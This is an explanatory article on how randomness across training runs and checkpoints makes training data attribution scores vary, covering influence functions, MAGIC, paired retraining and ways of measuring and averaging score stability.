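# How Data Attributions Vary Across Training Runs and Checkpoints, and How Averaging Stabilises Them

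## How randomness in training enters an attribution score

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a photograph of a deer for a horse. An attribution method gives every training image an attribution score, a number that estimates how much the image pushed the classifier towards or away from the mistake. People use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, decide which data to keep, and explain single predictions. The deer photograph is the query, the test example or behaviour we want to explain in terms of the training data. The measured output is the number we read from the trained model for that query. It is often the loss, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability.

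Training a neural network involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. These models give different measured outputs for the same query, and often different attribution scores too.

### Leave-one-out retraining and its shortcuts

The most direct way to find out what an example does is to take it away and train again. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write this leave-one-out influence as a difference of two losses:

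$$I(z_i, q) = L(q;\theta_{D\setminus z_i}) - L(q;\theta_D)$$

Here $D$ is the training set of $n$ examples, $z_i$ is one of them, and $D\setminus z_i$ is the set without it. The weights (the network's adjustable numbers) after training on $D$ are $\theta_D$, and $L(q;\theta)$ is the loss on the query $q$ of a model with weights $\theta$. A positive value means that removing the example raises the loss, so the example was helping.

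Scoring a whole training set this way takes $n+1$ training runs, which for a set of 50,000 images is already out of the question for most people. The influence function is a shortcut from robust statistics that needs no retraining. It starts from the objective that training minimises, the average loss over the $n$ examples, and gives $z_i$ a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in it. The best weights then shift at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$. Removing the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule carries the shift in the weights through to the query's loss:

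$$\hat I(z_i, q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta L$ is a gradient, a column of $p$ numbers that give how fast that loss changes with each weight. The transpose $\top$ turns the first column into a row, so the whole product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, the $p \times p$ table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse $H^{-1}$ makes the estimated shift large in directions where the loss curves little and small where it curves sharply.

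The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix: replace $H$ with an approximation $G$ (the Gauss–Newton Hessian) plus a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, so that an inverse always exists.

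A cruder score leaves the curvature out and keeps the gradient dot product:

$$\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\partial L(q;\theta)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i;\theta)}{\partial \theta_k}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th weight. The reasoning behind it is short. One training step on $z_i$ with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$, and to a first approximation that lowers the query's loss by $\eta$ times the dot product. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from $z_i$ helps on $q$.

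Sign conventions differ between papers, so it helps to check them before comparing numbers from two papers. Zhu and Cangelosi report the effect of giving an example more weight, so their scores are negative for helpful examples.

Many comparisons of attribution scores use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. It is the Pearson correlation (the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations) between the items' ranks in one list and their ranks in the other. It equals 1 when the two lists have the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For $m$ items without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum_j d_j^2/(m(m^2-1))$, where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $j$.

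*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses that correlation to grade an attribution method. The evaluator draws $m$ random subsets of the training set, each holding the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, and trains a model on each. The method's prediction of a model's measured output is the sum of the scores of the examples in its subset, with signs chosen so that a larger sum predicts a larger output. The LDS for a query is the Spearman correlation between the $m$ predictions and the $m$ actual outputs, and the method's overall LDS is the average over queries. *TRAK* defines the LDS as if training were deterministic, to keep the notation simple. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines the target as the output averaged over the randomness in training,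 because noise in the retrained models pulls the measured correlation towards zero.

### What a seed fixes

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) uses an earlier division of the sources of randomness into algorithmic sources, which people put into training on purpose, and implementation sources, which come with the hardware and software. A seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, can fix only the algorithmic kind.

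| Source of chance | What varies between runs | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random values the network begins with | Yes |
| Batch order | Which examples share an update, and when | Yes, if the data loader uses the seed |
| Augmentation | Random crops, flips and similar edits to the inputs | Yes, on the same condition |
| Dropout | Which units training switches off at each step | Yes |
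| Parallel arithmetic | The order of additions on the GPU, and which routine the library picks | No |

The word "seed" can cover different parts of this table in different papers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, the seed sets the shuffling of the data and the starting values of one small matrix added to the model. Other projects use separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order. In leave-one-out retraining, reusing the seed does not by itself reproduce the original run minus one example, because shuffling $n-1$ examples with the same seed generally gives a different order from shuffling $n$.

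Parallel arithmetic can give different results from run to run because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, whereas subtracting it first leaves 1. A GPU adds many numbers at once, and *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists operations in which the order of the additions changes from one launch to the next, as well as library routines that choose their algorithm according to available memory. Engineers can force deterministic versions of these operations, but many do not. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which re-running its software with the same seeds reproduces the data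 exactly, but not necessarily every trained weight bit for bit.

These rounding differences grow during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated the later training of a language model from the same base model with the same seed. The two runs' losses matched for two steps and differed from the third. They also compared three pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model that shared a seed, code, settings and starting weights. After step 1, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors (blocks of weights) already differed. The relative distance between the runs' weights was about 2.5 millionths at that point and about 2% by step 100. The logged loss, printed to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so the log did not show the earlier differences. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause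 is the attention routine, whose backward pass adds numbers in no fixed order, but their test did not isolate it.

They also followed one same-seed rerun to the end of its 69,369 steps. Its final weights were 94% as far from the original model's as the final weights of two runs with different seeds are from each other. So for a long run on ordinary hardware, reusing the seed brings the final weights only slightly closer to the original's than using a different seed would.

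Experiments disagree about which source of randomness causes the most variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which starting weights mattered more than data order, and another in which data order mattered more. It also replicates the finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between runs as changing every source, although this depended on how long training lasted. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 124-million-parameter language model, where a new seed for either the starting weights or the data order alone shifted the training-loss curve by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 on average. If any small disturbance can produce nearly as much variation as all the sources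 together, fixing one source while the others vary will not reduce the variation much.

### How far the outputs move

Models with different weights often behave almost the same on aggregate measures. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated several language-model runs with the same nominal seed, and the repeats ended within 0.0029 of the originals. But attribution usually concerns one query at a time, and behaviour on a single query varies much more between runs.

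In the classic measurement, Jordan used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and trained the same network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. At the longest training length, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.15 percentage points. Yet the networks classified one particular test image correctly in only 36.2% of runs, and another in 60.7%. The results on these two images were almost independent of each other. 21.83% of networks got both right, compared with the 21.97% expected if the results were fully independent.

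Because of that near-independence, the variations on the 10,000 test images average out, and overall accuracy changes little between runs. For the first image alone, the standard deviation of "right or wrong" across runs is about 0.48, more than 300 times that of overall accuracy. An attribution score for that image has to explain an output that varies this much with no change in the data. Jordan's image is a borderline case, and most CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly in nearly every run, but people tend to want explanations for borderline and surprising predictions.

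Newer work suggests that randomness in training causes fewer problems in image classification than in some other settings. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments, with 100 seeds each, on image classifiers and time-series forecasting models. The spread of results was often not bell-shaped, and the forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, even the aggregate benchmark score varied between training runs, by roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points implied by the benchmark's 1,000 items. Jordan had earlier found smaller but real differences in quality between fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT-Large. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a single query's output is stable, and in fine-tuning the benchmark score itself may not be stable.

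### Chance enters twice

The measured output is a function $f(D, \xi)$, where $D$ is the training data and $\xi$ stands for every chance event in the run: starting weights, batch order, augmentation, dropout and the order of additions on the GPU. A seed fixes part of $\xi$. The classical formulas treat the trained weights as a function of $D$ alone. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes viewing each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which the data determines.

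Following Vary and colleagues, one can split the output into an average and a deviation,

$$f(D,\xi) = F(D) + \varepsilon(D,\xi),$$

where $F(D)$ is the mean over all possible runs on $D$, and $\varepsilon$ is the training noise, which averages to zero. Now remove an example $z$ and train again. The second run has its own chance events $\xi'$, and the difference that one observes is

$$f(D\setminus z,\xi') - f(D,\xi) = \big[F(D\setminus z) - F(D)\big] + \big[\varepsilon(D\setminus z,\xi') - \varepsilon(D,\xi)\big].$$

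The first bracket is the average effect of removing $z$. The second is the noise from two separate runs, whose variances add if the runs are independent. For one example among tens of thousands, the first bracket is usually tiny. There is no reason for the second to shrink as the dataset grows, since it would be there even if $z$ had no effect. The "true effect" that retraining measures is therefore partly chance, which is the first way randomness enters an attribution score. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that this ground truth does vary, mainly because of the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

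An influence function involves no second run, so one might hope it escapes the problem. It does not, because someone has to choose the weights at which to evaluate it, and those weights come from a run:

$$\hat I(z,q;\xi) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta_{D,\xi})^\top H_{D,\xi}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_{D,\xi}).$$

Both gradients and the Hessian depend on $\xi$; only $n$ does not. The gradient dot product also depends on $\xi$. Some methods add their own randomness. TRAK, which Park and colleagues proposed alongside the LDS, compresses gradients with random projections, and other methods estimate the curvature from random samples. Vary and colleagues use a separate symbol, $\zeta$, for all the randomness on the estimating side. *f-INE* (2025) shows that, in practice, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (a method built on gradient dot products) all give inconsistent scores when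 only the shuffling of the data changes.

So when a score disagrees with a retraining experiment, the method may be wrong, or the retrained models or the model that supplied the gradients may have been unrepresentative by chance. These two sources of noise have to be reduced separately, by retraining more models to steady the experiment's result and by averaging scores over several models to steady the estimate.

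A small hypothetical case shows how bad the first problem can be. Four runs include a certain training example and four leave it out, and we measure each run's loss on the same query.

| Run | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Without minus with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.02 |

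Removing the example raises the loss by 0.02 on average, which would make the example slightly helpful. The third pair of runs alone would give an effect more than nine times as large. The example would look harmful from the second pair alone, and the error in that estimate would be larger in magnitude than the estimate itself.

The pairing of the rows is also arbitrary, unless the two runs in each row share their chance events. Any of the four runs with the example could be paired with any of the four without it. Of the sixteen possible pairs, ten make the example look helpful and six make it look harmful, with differences from −0.11 to +0.19. If the eight runs are independent, the standard error of the mean difference (the typical error of an average from this many runs) is about 0.05, more than twice the mean difference of 0.02, so these runs cannot settle whether the example helps. An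 influence function would use only the four models trained with the example and give one score for each. Its formula doesn't guarantee that those scores agree in sign either.

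## Choosing between one model's influence and the average over runs

The eight runs in that table were meant to estimate the effect of removing an example, averaged over the randomness in training. Someone who has to explain the deer mistake may instead want to know whether their one classifier would still have made it without a particular photograph, and that question can have a different answer.

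Single-run influence is the effect of removing $z$ when every chance event $\xi$ of one particular run stays as it was:

$$\tau(z;\xi) = f(D\setminus z,\xi) - f(D,\xi)$$

Expected influence is the mean of that effect over all the runs that could have happened:

$$\bar\tau(z) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\tau(z;\xi)] = F(D\setminus z) - F(D)$$

A toy model shows how much one model's influence can differ from the average over runs. The model is a single number, its prediction, which starts at 0. Each update moves the prediction halfway to a training example's target. The model trains once on each of two examples, A with target 1 and B with target 3, and only their order is random.

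| Order | Prediction with both | Prediction without A | Single-run influence of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.75 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| B, then A | 1.25 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

If the two orders are equally likely, the expected influence of A is exactly zero, although A moved the prediction by 0.25 in every run. (Removing A also makes the prediction the same in both orders, which would count as influence for Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who look at the whole distribution of outputs.)

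### Which question goes with which use

Explaining or auditing a deployed model calls for single-run influence, because the other models that training might have produced are not in use. Expected influence is the right measure for choosing data for a future run, since that run's randomness will differ. *f-INE* warns that data deleted because it looked unimportant in one run may turn out to matter in the next.

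Data selection sometimes serves the current run instead of a future one. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also studies selection during training, where the scores decide which examples the current run uses next. These scores come from the same run they are meant to improve, so single-run influence over the next few steps is the right target. In the paper's experiments, this kind of selection often matched or beat choosing all the data beforehand.

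An outside auditor may have only the final weights. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out that such an auditor cannot determine what an example contributed during training. They propose measuring the model's sensitivity to the example instead. This means training the given model a little further with and without the example, subtracting the outputs, and averaging over the random order of the further training. The starting model stays fixed, so the average covers only the further training. They also show that common gradient scores, including influence functions, approximate this sensitivity. A gradient score from one finished model is therefore safest to read as that model's present sensitivity, and treating it as either kind of influence defined above requires further evidence.

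| Task | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| Explain or audit a deployed model, with its training code and records | Single-run influence |
| Audit a released model from its final weights | Sensitivity to further training |
| Choose data for a future run | Expected influence |
| Choose the next batches of a run in progress | Single-run influence over the next steps |

### How MAGIC estimates single-run influence

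Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, start from the error of any prediction $\hat f$ of a model's output after a change to the data. Averaged over the randomness in training, the squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}_\xi[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\xi(f)$$

A better method can shrink the first part. The second part is training noise, which no prediction made from the data alone can reduce. If $\xi$ is fixed, however, the second part is zero, because the output depends only on the data. Their method then works in four steps.

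1. Fix all the randomness, including the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss wherever it appears. Ordinary training has every weight at 1, and a weight of 0 takes away the example's contribution. The measured output is now an ordinary function $f(w)$ of the weights.
3. Differentiate $f$ with respect to every $w_i$, through the whole training run.
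4. Predict the effect of removing a set of examples $S$ by following the derivatives in a straight line from 1 to 0:

$$\hat f(\text{without } S) = f(\mathbf 1) - \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The third step is the difficult one. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ updates (the network's weights and anything the optimiser remembers), and let $h_t$ be the update that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. By the chain rule,

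$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,w)}{\partial w_i}$$

where $T$ is the number of updates. The calculation starts at the end of training, with the derivative of the output with respect to the final state, and works backwards one update at a time. At each update it adds the direct effect of the examples in that batch, then carries the derivative back to the previous state.

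Going backwards through training requires every intermediate state, and storing them all would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few states and re-runs training from them to recover the rest. This works only because training is deterministic. The number of saved states grows with the logarithm of $T$, and the re-running takes roughly $T\log T$ extra updates.

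Unlike the classical influence function, MAGIC needs no inverse Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum, but it assumes that the output changes roughly linearly as the training examples' weights go from 1 to 0. In the toy model with A first, the derivatives are 0.25 for A and 1.25 for B, and they exactly predict the effect of removing either example alone. If both are removed, the predicted fall in the output is 1.5, but the true fall is 1.75, because the size of B's update depends on whether A came before it.

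### How well it predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the language model Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and computed the LDS. Their baselines were TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence-function method that uses a structured approximation of the curvature. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.25 for the baselines. On Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while the baselines scored no better than chance. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

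Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, ran MAGIC again, with 300 retrained models at each removal size. (Ilyas is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.)

| Setting | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ten seeds | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, four runs | 0.995 | 0.996 |

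These numbers are very high for data attribution, but they are not comparable with an LDS computed against outputs averaged over several retrainings. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC. Ilyas and Engstrom themselves describe earlier methods as predicting average behaviour, and even a perfect prediction of the average would correlate imperfectly with one run's outputs. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is partly due to this difference in targets, though it is hard to say how much.

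One of MAGIC's two practical limits is compute. Each query needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. MAGIC is still fast for a single query (TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long on CIFAR-10), but a thousand queries would need a thousand of these passes. Chen and colleagues spread 100 backward passes over 500 CIFAR-10 queries, but the LDS fell to 0.45.

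The second limit is that the training routine must be smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through a standard routine often gives infinite or useless derivatives, so one usually has to modify the routine first. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report in *MathaMAGICal* that almost 45% of the scores overflowed over a 30,518-step run of an 86-million-parameter language model. Clipping the derivatives made the scores finite, but their LDS was only about 0.2.

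### Is single-run attribution the harder problem?

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that someone who could predict perfectly how each specific model would respond to a change in the data could average those predictions over many seeds to get the expected response, but nobody could work out from the average alone how any one model would respond. In the toy model, −0.25 and +0.25 average to the correct 0, but they cannot be recovered from the 0.

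The argument is correct for perfect predictions and complete averages. Suppose the estimate for each run is $\tau(z;\xi) + e(\xi)$, where $e$ is the method's error. Averaging over $K$ independent runs gives an estimate whose mean is $\bar\tau(z) + \mathbb{E}_\xi[e(\xi)]$. Averaging therefore doesn't remove an error that has the same sign in every run, and the linear approximation could easily produce one. The variance of the averaged estimate shrinks only as $1/K$, and each extra run requires training another model and computing another backward pass for every query.

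Predictions of a single model's influence are also easier to check than predictions of the average. With the randomness fixed, retraining once on a given subset gives the exact output. Checking a prediction of the average requires retraining several times on each subset, and the resulting target is still noisy. Someone who only wants the average can estimate it directly from retrained models, without solving the single-run problem. MAGIC's success therefore helps with explaining individual models, and offers a possible but compute-intensive way to estimate expected influence.

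### Paired retraining

The same idea of holding chance fixed is useful without any derivatives. In paired retraining, one trains with the example and without it, using the same random choices both times. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the measured output between runs, which we take to be the same with and without the example, and let $r$ be the correlation between the paired outputs. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f(D\setminus z,\xi) - f(D,\xi)\big] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

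Two independent runs have $r = 0$, so their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. At $r = 0.9$, pairing cuts this variance to a tenth, so one pair gives as precise an estimate as the average of ten unpaired comparisons. Pairing doesn't change the variance when $r = 0$ and increases it when $r$ is negative. Averaging over $K$ independent pairs divides the variance by $K$.

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers, and it can work very well. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) used it on an economic simulator to estimate how a universal basic income would change wealth inequality. Paired outcomes had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to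 0.018, which is too wide to show whether inequality rose or fell.

The difference within a pair is the single-run influence $\tau(z;\xi)$, so $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ is also the variance of single-run influence across runs. This variance is small relative to the training noise when $r$ is close to 1. When $r$ is close to 0, single-run influences vary as much as the differences between unrelated runs, and pairing does not help estimate the average, although each pair still gives the correct influence for its own run.

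Neural networks can have a very low $r$, because small changes grow during training. In Jordan's replication of the one-weight experiment, networks that shared a seed but started with a 0.1% difference in a single weight disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions after 128 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. The ratio of these two rates estimates $1-r$ for the predicted class, which puts $r$ at about 0.01. In short training runs the rates were 7.0–7.5% and about 8.5%, so $r$ was somewhere between 0.12 and 0.18. Removing a training example is also a small change, and Summers and Dinneen argue in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that the cause of the change makes no difference.

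The timing of the change matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a network with identical batches and augmentation and disturbed one copy at a chosen moment. Changing one weight at the start led the copies to different solutions, but the same disturbances had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable in fine-tuning. Pairing should therefore help more in fine-tuning than in long training from scratch, where every example first appears during the sensitive early period or soon after it. MAGIC's better results on the fine-tuned language model than on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, but the two settings differ in many other ways.

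### Setting a weight to zero or deleting the example

Pairing works only if the two runs share their random choices. Reusing the seed after deleting an example usually doesn't ensure this, because the deletion changes the shuffle. The comparison then measures the effect of a new data order as well as that of the missing example.

Setting the example's loss weight to zero avoids the problem. The example adds nothing to the gradient but keeps its place in the batch, so all the other examples stay where they were. Chen and colleagues retrained their models this way. The code should still divide the batch's loss by the original batch size, or the remaining examples will count for slightly more. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each example's internal signals using averages over the batch, a zero-weight example still affects the others through those averages unless the code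 masks it there too.

Deng and colleagues, who define influence by leaving an example out of one particular update, replay the recorded batches for the same reason. They found that the remaining differences from GPU arithmetic were small compared with the other errors in their scores. That may not hold for long runs, since Chang and colleagues' same-seed runs ended up far apart. A simple precaution is to repeat the full-data run unchanged. If the measured output differs, pairing cannot remove that part of the noise, and one needs deterministic GPU operations before speaking of "the same run without this example".

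Keeping the later data fixed can be questionable in reinforcement learning, because the model's behaviour determines what data it collects next. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes the effect of replaying the recorded data without one update from the effect of letting the altered model collect new data from that point. He gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs, so setting an update's weight to zero and replaying the recorded data can give the wrong sign for the second effect.

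### Using one target as evidence for the other

Single-run influence is useful when people want to know why a particular model made a mistake. It is harder to interpret when $r$ is low, because removing almost any example might then change the model's answer on a borderline query, and a large effect may have little to do with what the example contains. Before blaming a photograph for the deer mistake, it would help to remove some random photographs under the same fixed randomness and check whether the suspected photograph has an unusually large effect.

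Expected influence is a property of the data and the training procedure, so others can check it with their own runs, and it is the right basis for deciding what to train on. But it may not describe any model that has actually been trained. As A in the toy model shows, an example whose expected influence is near zero can still affect an individual model, so an auditor who finds such a value cannot conclude that the example played no part in the deployed model's behaviour.

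The opposite mistake is probably more common, because most people have enough compute for only one run. They compute scores on one model, find that the scores predict retraining well under the same randomness, and use them to clean the dataset for the next model. Accuracy within a run does not justify that step, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments, rankings that predicted retraining in their own run had almost no correlation with the rankings from other seeds.

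## Measuring how much scores change between runs

Anyone who can afford a few extra training runs can check whether scores carry over from one run to another before acting on them.

### Designing the repeated runs

First fix the queries, the training examples to score and the settings of the attribution method. Then repeat the calculation in stages:

1. Score the same trained model twice, with fresh random projections, curvature samples or generated text. Any difference comes from the attribution method.
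2. Retrain with every seed unchanged and score the new model. Any further difference comes from the hardware and software.
3. Train several models that differ only in their starting weights, then several that differ only in their data order.
4. Train several models with everything varying, because a future run will vary in all these ways.

One source alone can produce nearly as much variation as all of them together, so the separate effects may not add up to the total.

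*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) shows why it matters to check how much scores vary on a single trained model. It tested whether gradient-based scores can identify the practice attempts that taught a model a behaviour during reinforcement learning. On an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance, scores based on the gradient's direction reached 0.624 for one trained model. With newly generated text from the same saved model, they reached only 0.526, which was indistinguishable from chance. Retraining also changed the conclusion. Across three runs with identical settings, only the gradient's size looked informative in one, only its direction in another, and both in the third.

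Results are easier to interpret when people state what each seed controls. Vary and colleagues do this for their GPT-2 experiment, where the pretrained weights stay fixed and the seed sets the data order and dropout. Runs like these cannot show how scores would change with a differently pretrained model.

Leave-one-out retraining needs more training runs, because each removed example requires its own models. In one experiment, *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for large datasets, used 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. All 51 models for a seed shared their starting weights, data order and batches, so the comparisons were paired. *LoRIF* drew the 50 examples at random before computing any scores, so the results also cover examples that no method ranked highly.

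### Comparing the scores

Write $s_r(z,q)$ for the score of training example $z$ on query $q$ in run $r$, with $R$ runs in all.

| Statistic | How to compute it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | For each query, correlate two runs' rankings of all the training examples, then average over queries and pairs of runs | Disagreement at the top of the list, and changes in the size of the scores |
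| Pearson correlation | The same, using the scores themselves | Disagreement about most examples, if a few have very large scores |
| Top-$k$ overlap | Count how many of one run's $k$ highest-scoring examples are also in the other run's top $k$, and divide by $k$ | Everything below the cut-off |
| Mean and standard deviation | For each example and query, take both over the $R$ runs | The shape of the distribution, such as runs that split into two groups with opposite signs |

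High correlations can come from very coarse agreement. Suppose a training set has two equally large classes, and two runs both score every image of the query's class above the others but order the images within each class at random. Spearman's correlation between the runs is still about 0.75, yet the top tenths of the two rankings share only 20% of their examples, against 10% by chance. It therefore helps to also compute the correlation within each class.

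Pearson's correlation also depends on which examples are compared. If the noise in every score has variance $v$, and the examples' mean scores have variance $V$, the correlation between two runs is roughly $V/(V+v)$. Adding a few near-copies of the query to the training set would increase $V$ and so raise the correlation, without making any other score more repeatable.

The mean and standard deviation of each score across runs show which individual scores to distrust, while correlation and overlap only describe whole lists. The standard deviation is the typical distance between one run's score and the mean. More runs give a more precise estimate of it but do not make it smaller. With ten runs and roughly bell-shaped noise, the error in this estimate is about a quarter of its value. The standard error of the mean, which is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt R$ for $R$ runs, does shrink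 with more runs.

None of these statistics measures whether a score is correct. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models pretrained on synthetic tables, points out that two methods can each give repeatable scores and still disagree about which training tasks matter. It reports stabilities between 0.70 and 0.85 for four attribution methods. These figures cover both seed and checkpoint variants. Checkpoints from one run share most of their history, so including them can make scores look more repeatable than they are between separate runs. Individual scores can also change a lot even when the error bars on an LDS are small, because the LDS is averaged over many queries.

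### Averaging helps some methods more than others

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, made an early version of this comparison. They trained small convolutional networks on two easy tasks: telling handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST (1,000 training images) and As from Bs in CoMNIST (about 800). They varied the starting weights, the data order or the batch size while holding everything else fixed. Using four seeds, they compared six pairs of models on 200 test images per task. The results for new starting weights were as follows.

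| Method | MNIST: Spearman | MNIST: top-tenth overlap | CoMNIST: Spearman | CoMNIST: top-tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 18.8% | 0.004 | 11.6% |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 26.1% | 0.004 | 26.8% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.830 | 55.8% | 0.937 | 63.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 59.1% | 0.909 | 63.4% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.867 | 55.4% | 0.824 | 34.6% |

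(The gradient cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients.)

Leave-one-out retraining, which people often use as the ground truth for the other methods, gave scores that hardly agreed between runs. That is less surprising on tasks this easy, where the networks were 95–100% accurate and removing one image in a thousand should change very little. The influence functions' rankings were also unrelated between runs, although the top 10% of examples overlapped more than twice as much as expected by chance. This could happen if the same examples had large scores in every run but the signs changed. Part of the instability may be numerical, because small changes in the damping (the multiple of the identity added to the Hessian) also changed the scores a lot.

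Gradient cosine scores on CoMNIST have a Pearson correlation of 0.963 between runs, but only about a third of the examples in one run's top tenth are also in another's. Because there are only two classes, much of that correlation may just reflect agreement about which images belong to the query's class.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommended averaging each score over many models, and later work usually cites them for the advice to use expected scores. To test it, they computed averages over two separate sets of 20 models, varying both starting weights and data order, and compared the two averages. TracIn's Spearman correlation rose from 0.746 for single models to 0.936 on MNIST, and from 0.931 to 0.988 on CoMNIST. Leave-one-out retraining rose only from 0.050 to 0.130 on MNIST and stayed near zero on CoMNIST. Influence functions stayed near zero on both. So 20 models were enough for scores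 that already repeated fairly well, and far too few for the noisiest ones. (The number of runs an average needs depends on how large the noise is relative to the effect.)

They also tested whether the averaged scores identified training images known to cause a behaviour. They added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of one class, gave them the other class's label, and checked whether these poisoned images scored highly for test images with the same trigger. All the averaged methods passed this test on MNIST, but only the gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn passed on CoMNIST. Representer point selection, which divides a prediction into contributions from training examples, failed on CoMNIST even though its averaged rankings had a correlation of 0.939 between the two sets of models. High stability therefore doesn't guarantee that a method finds the examples that caused the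 behaviour.

### Testing leave-one-out effects against training noise

An average does not show how much the runs differed. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh argue that people should look at the variance of an attribution score as well as its mean. They wanted to know how often the effect of removing one training image can be distinguished from training noise.

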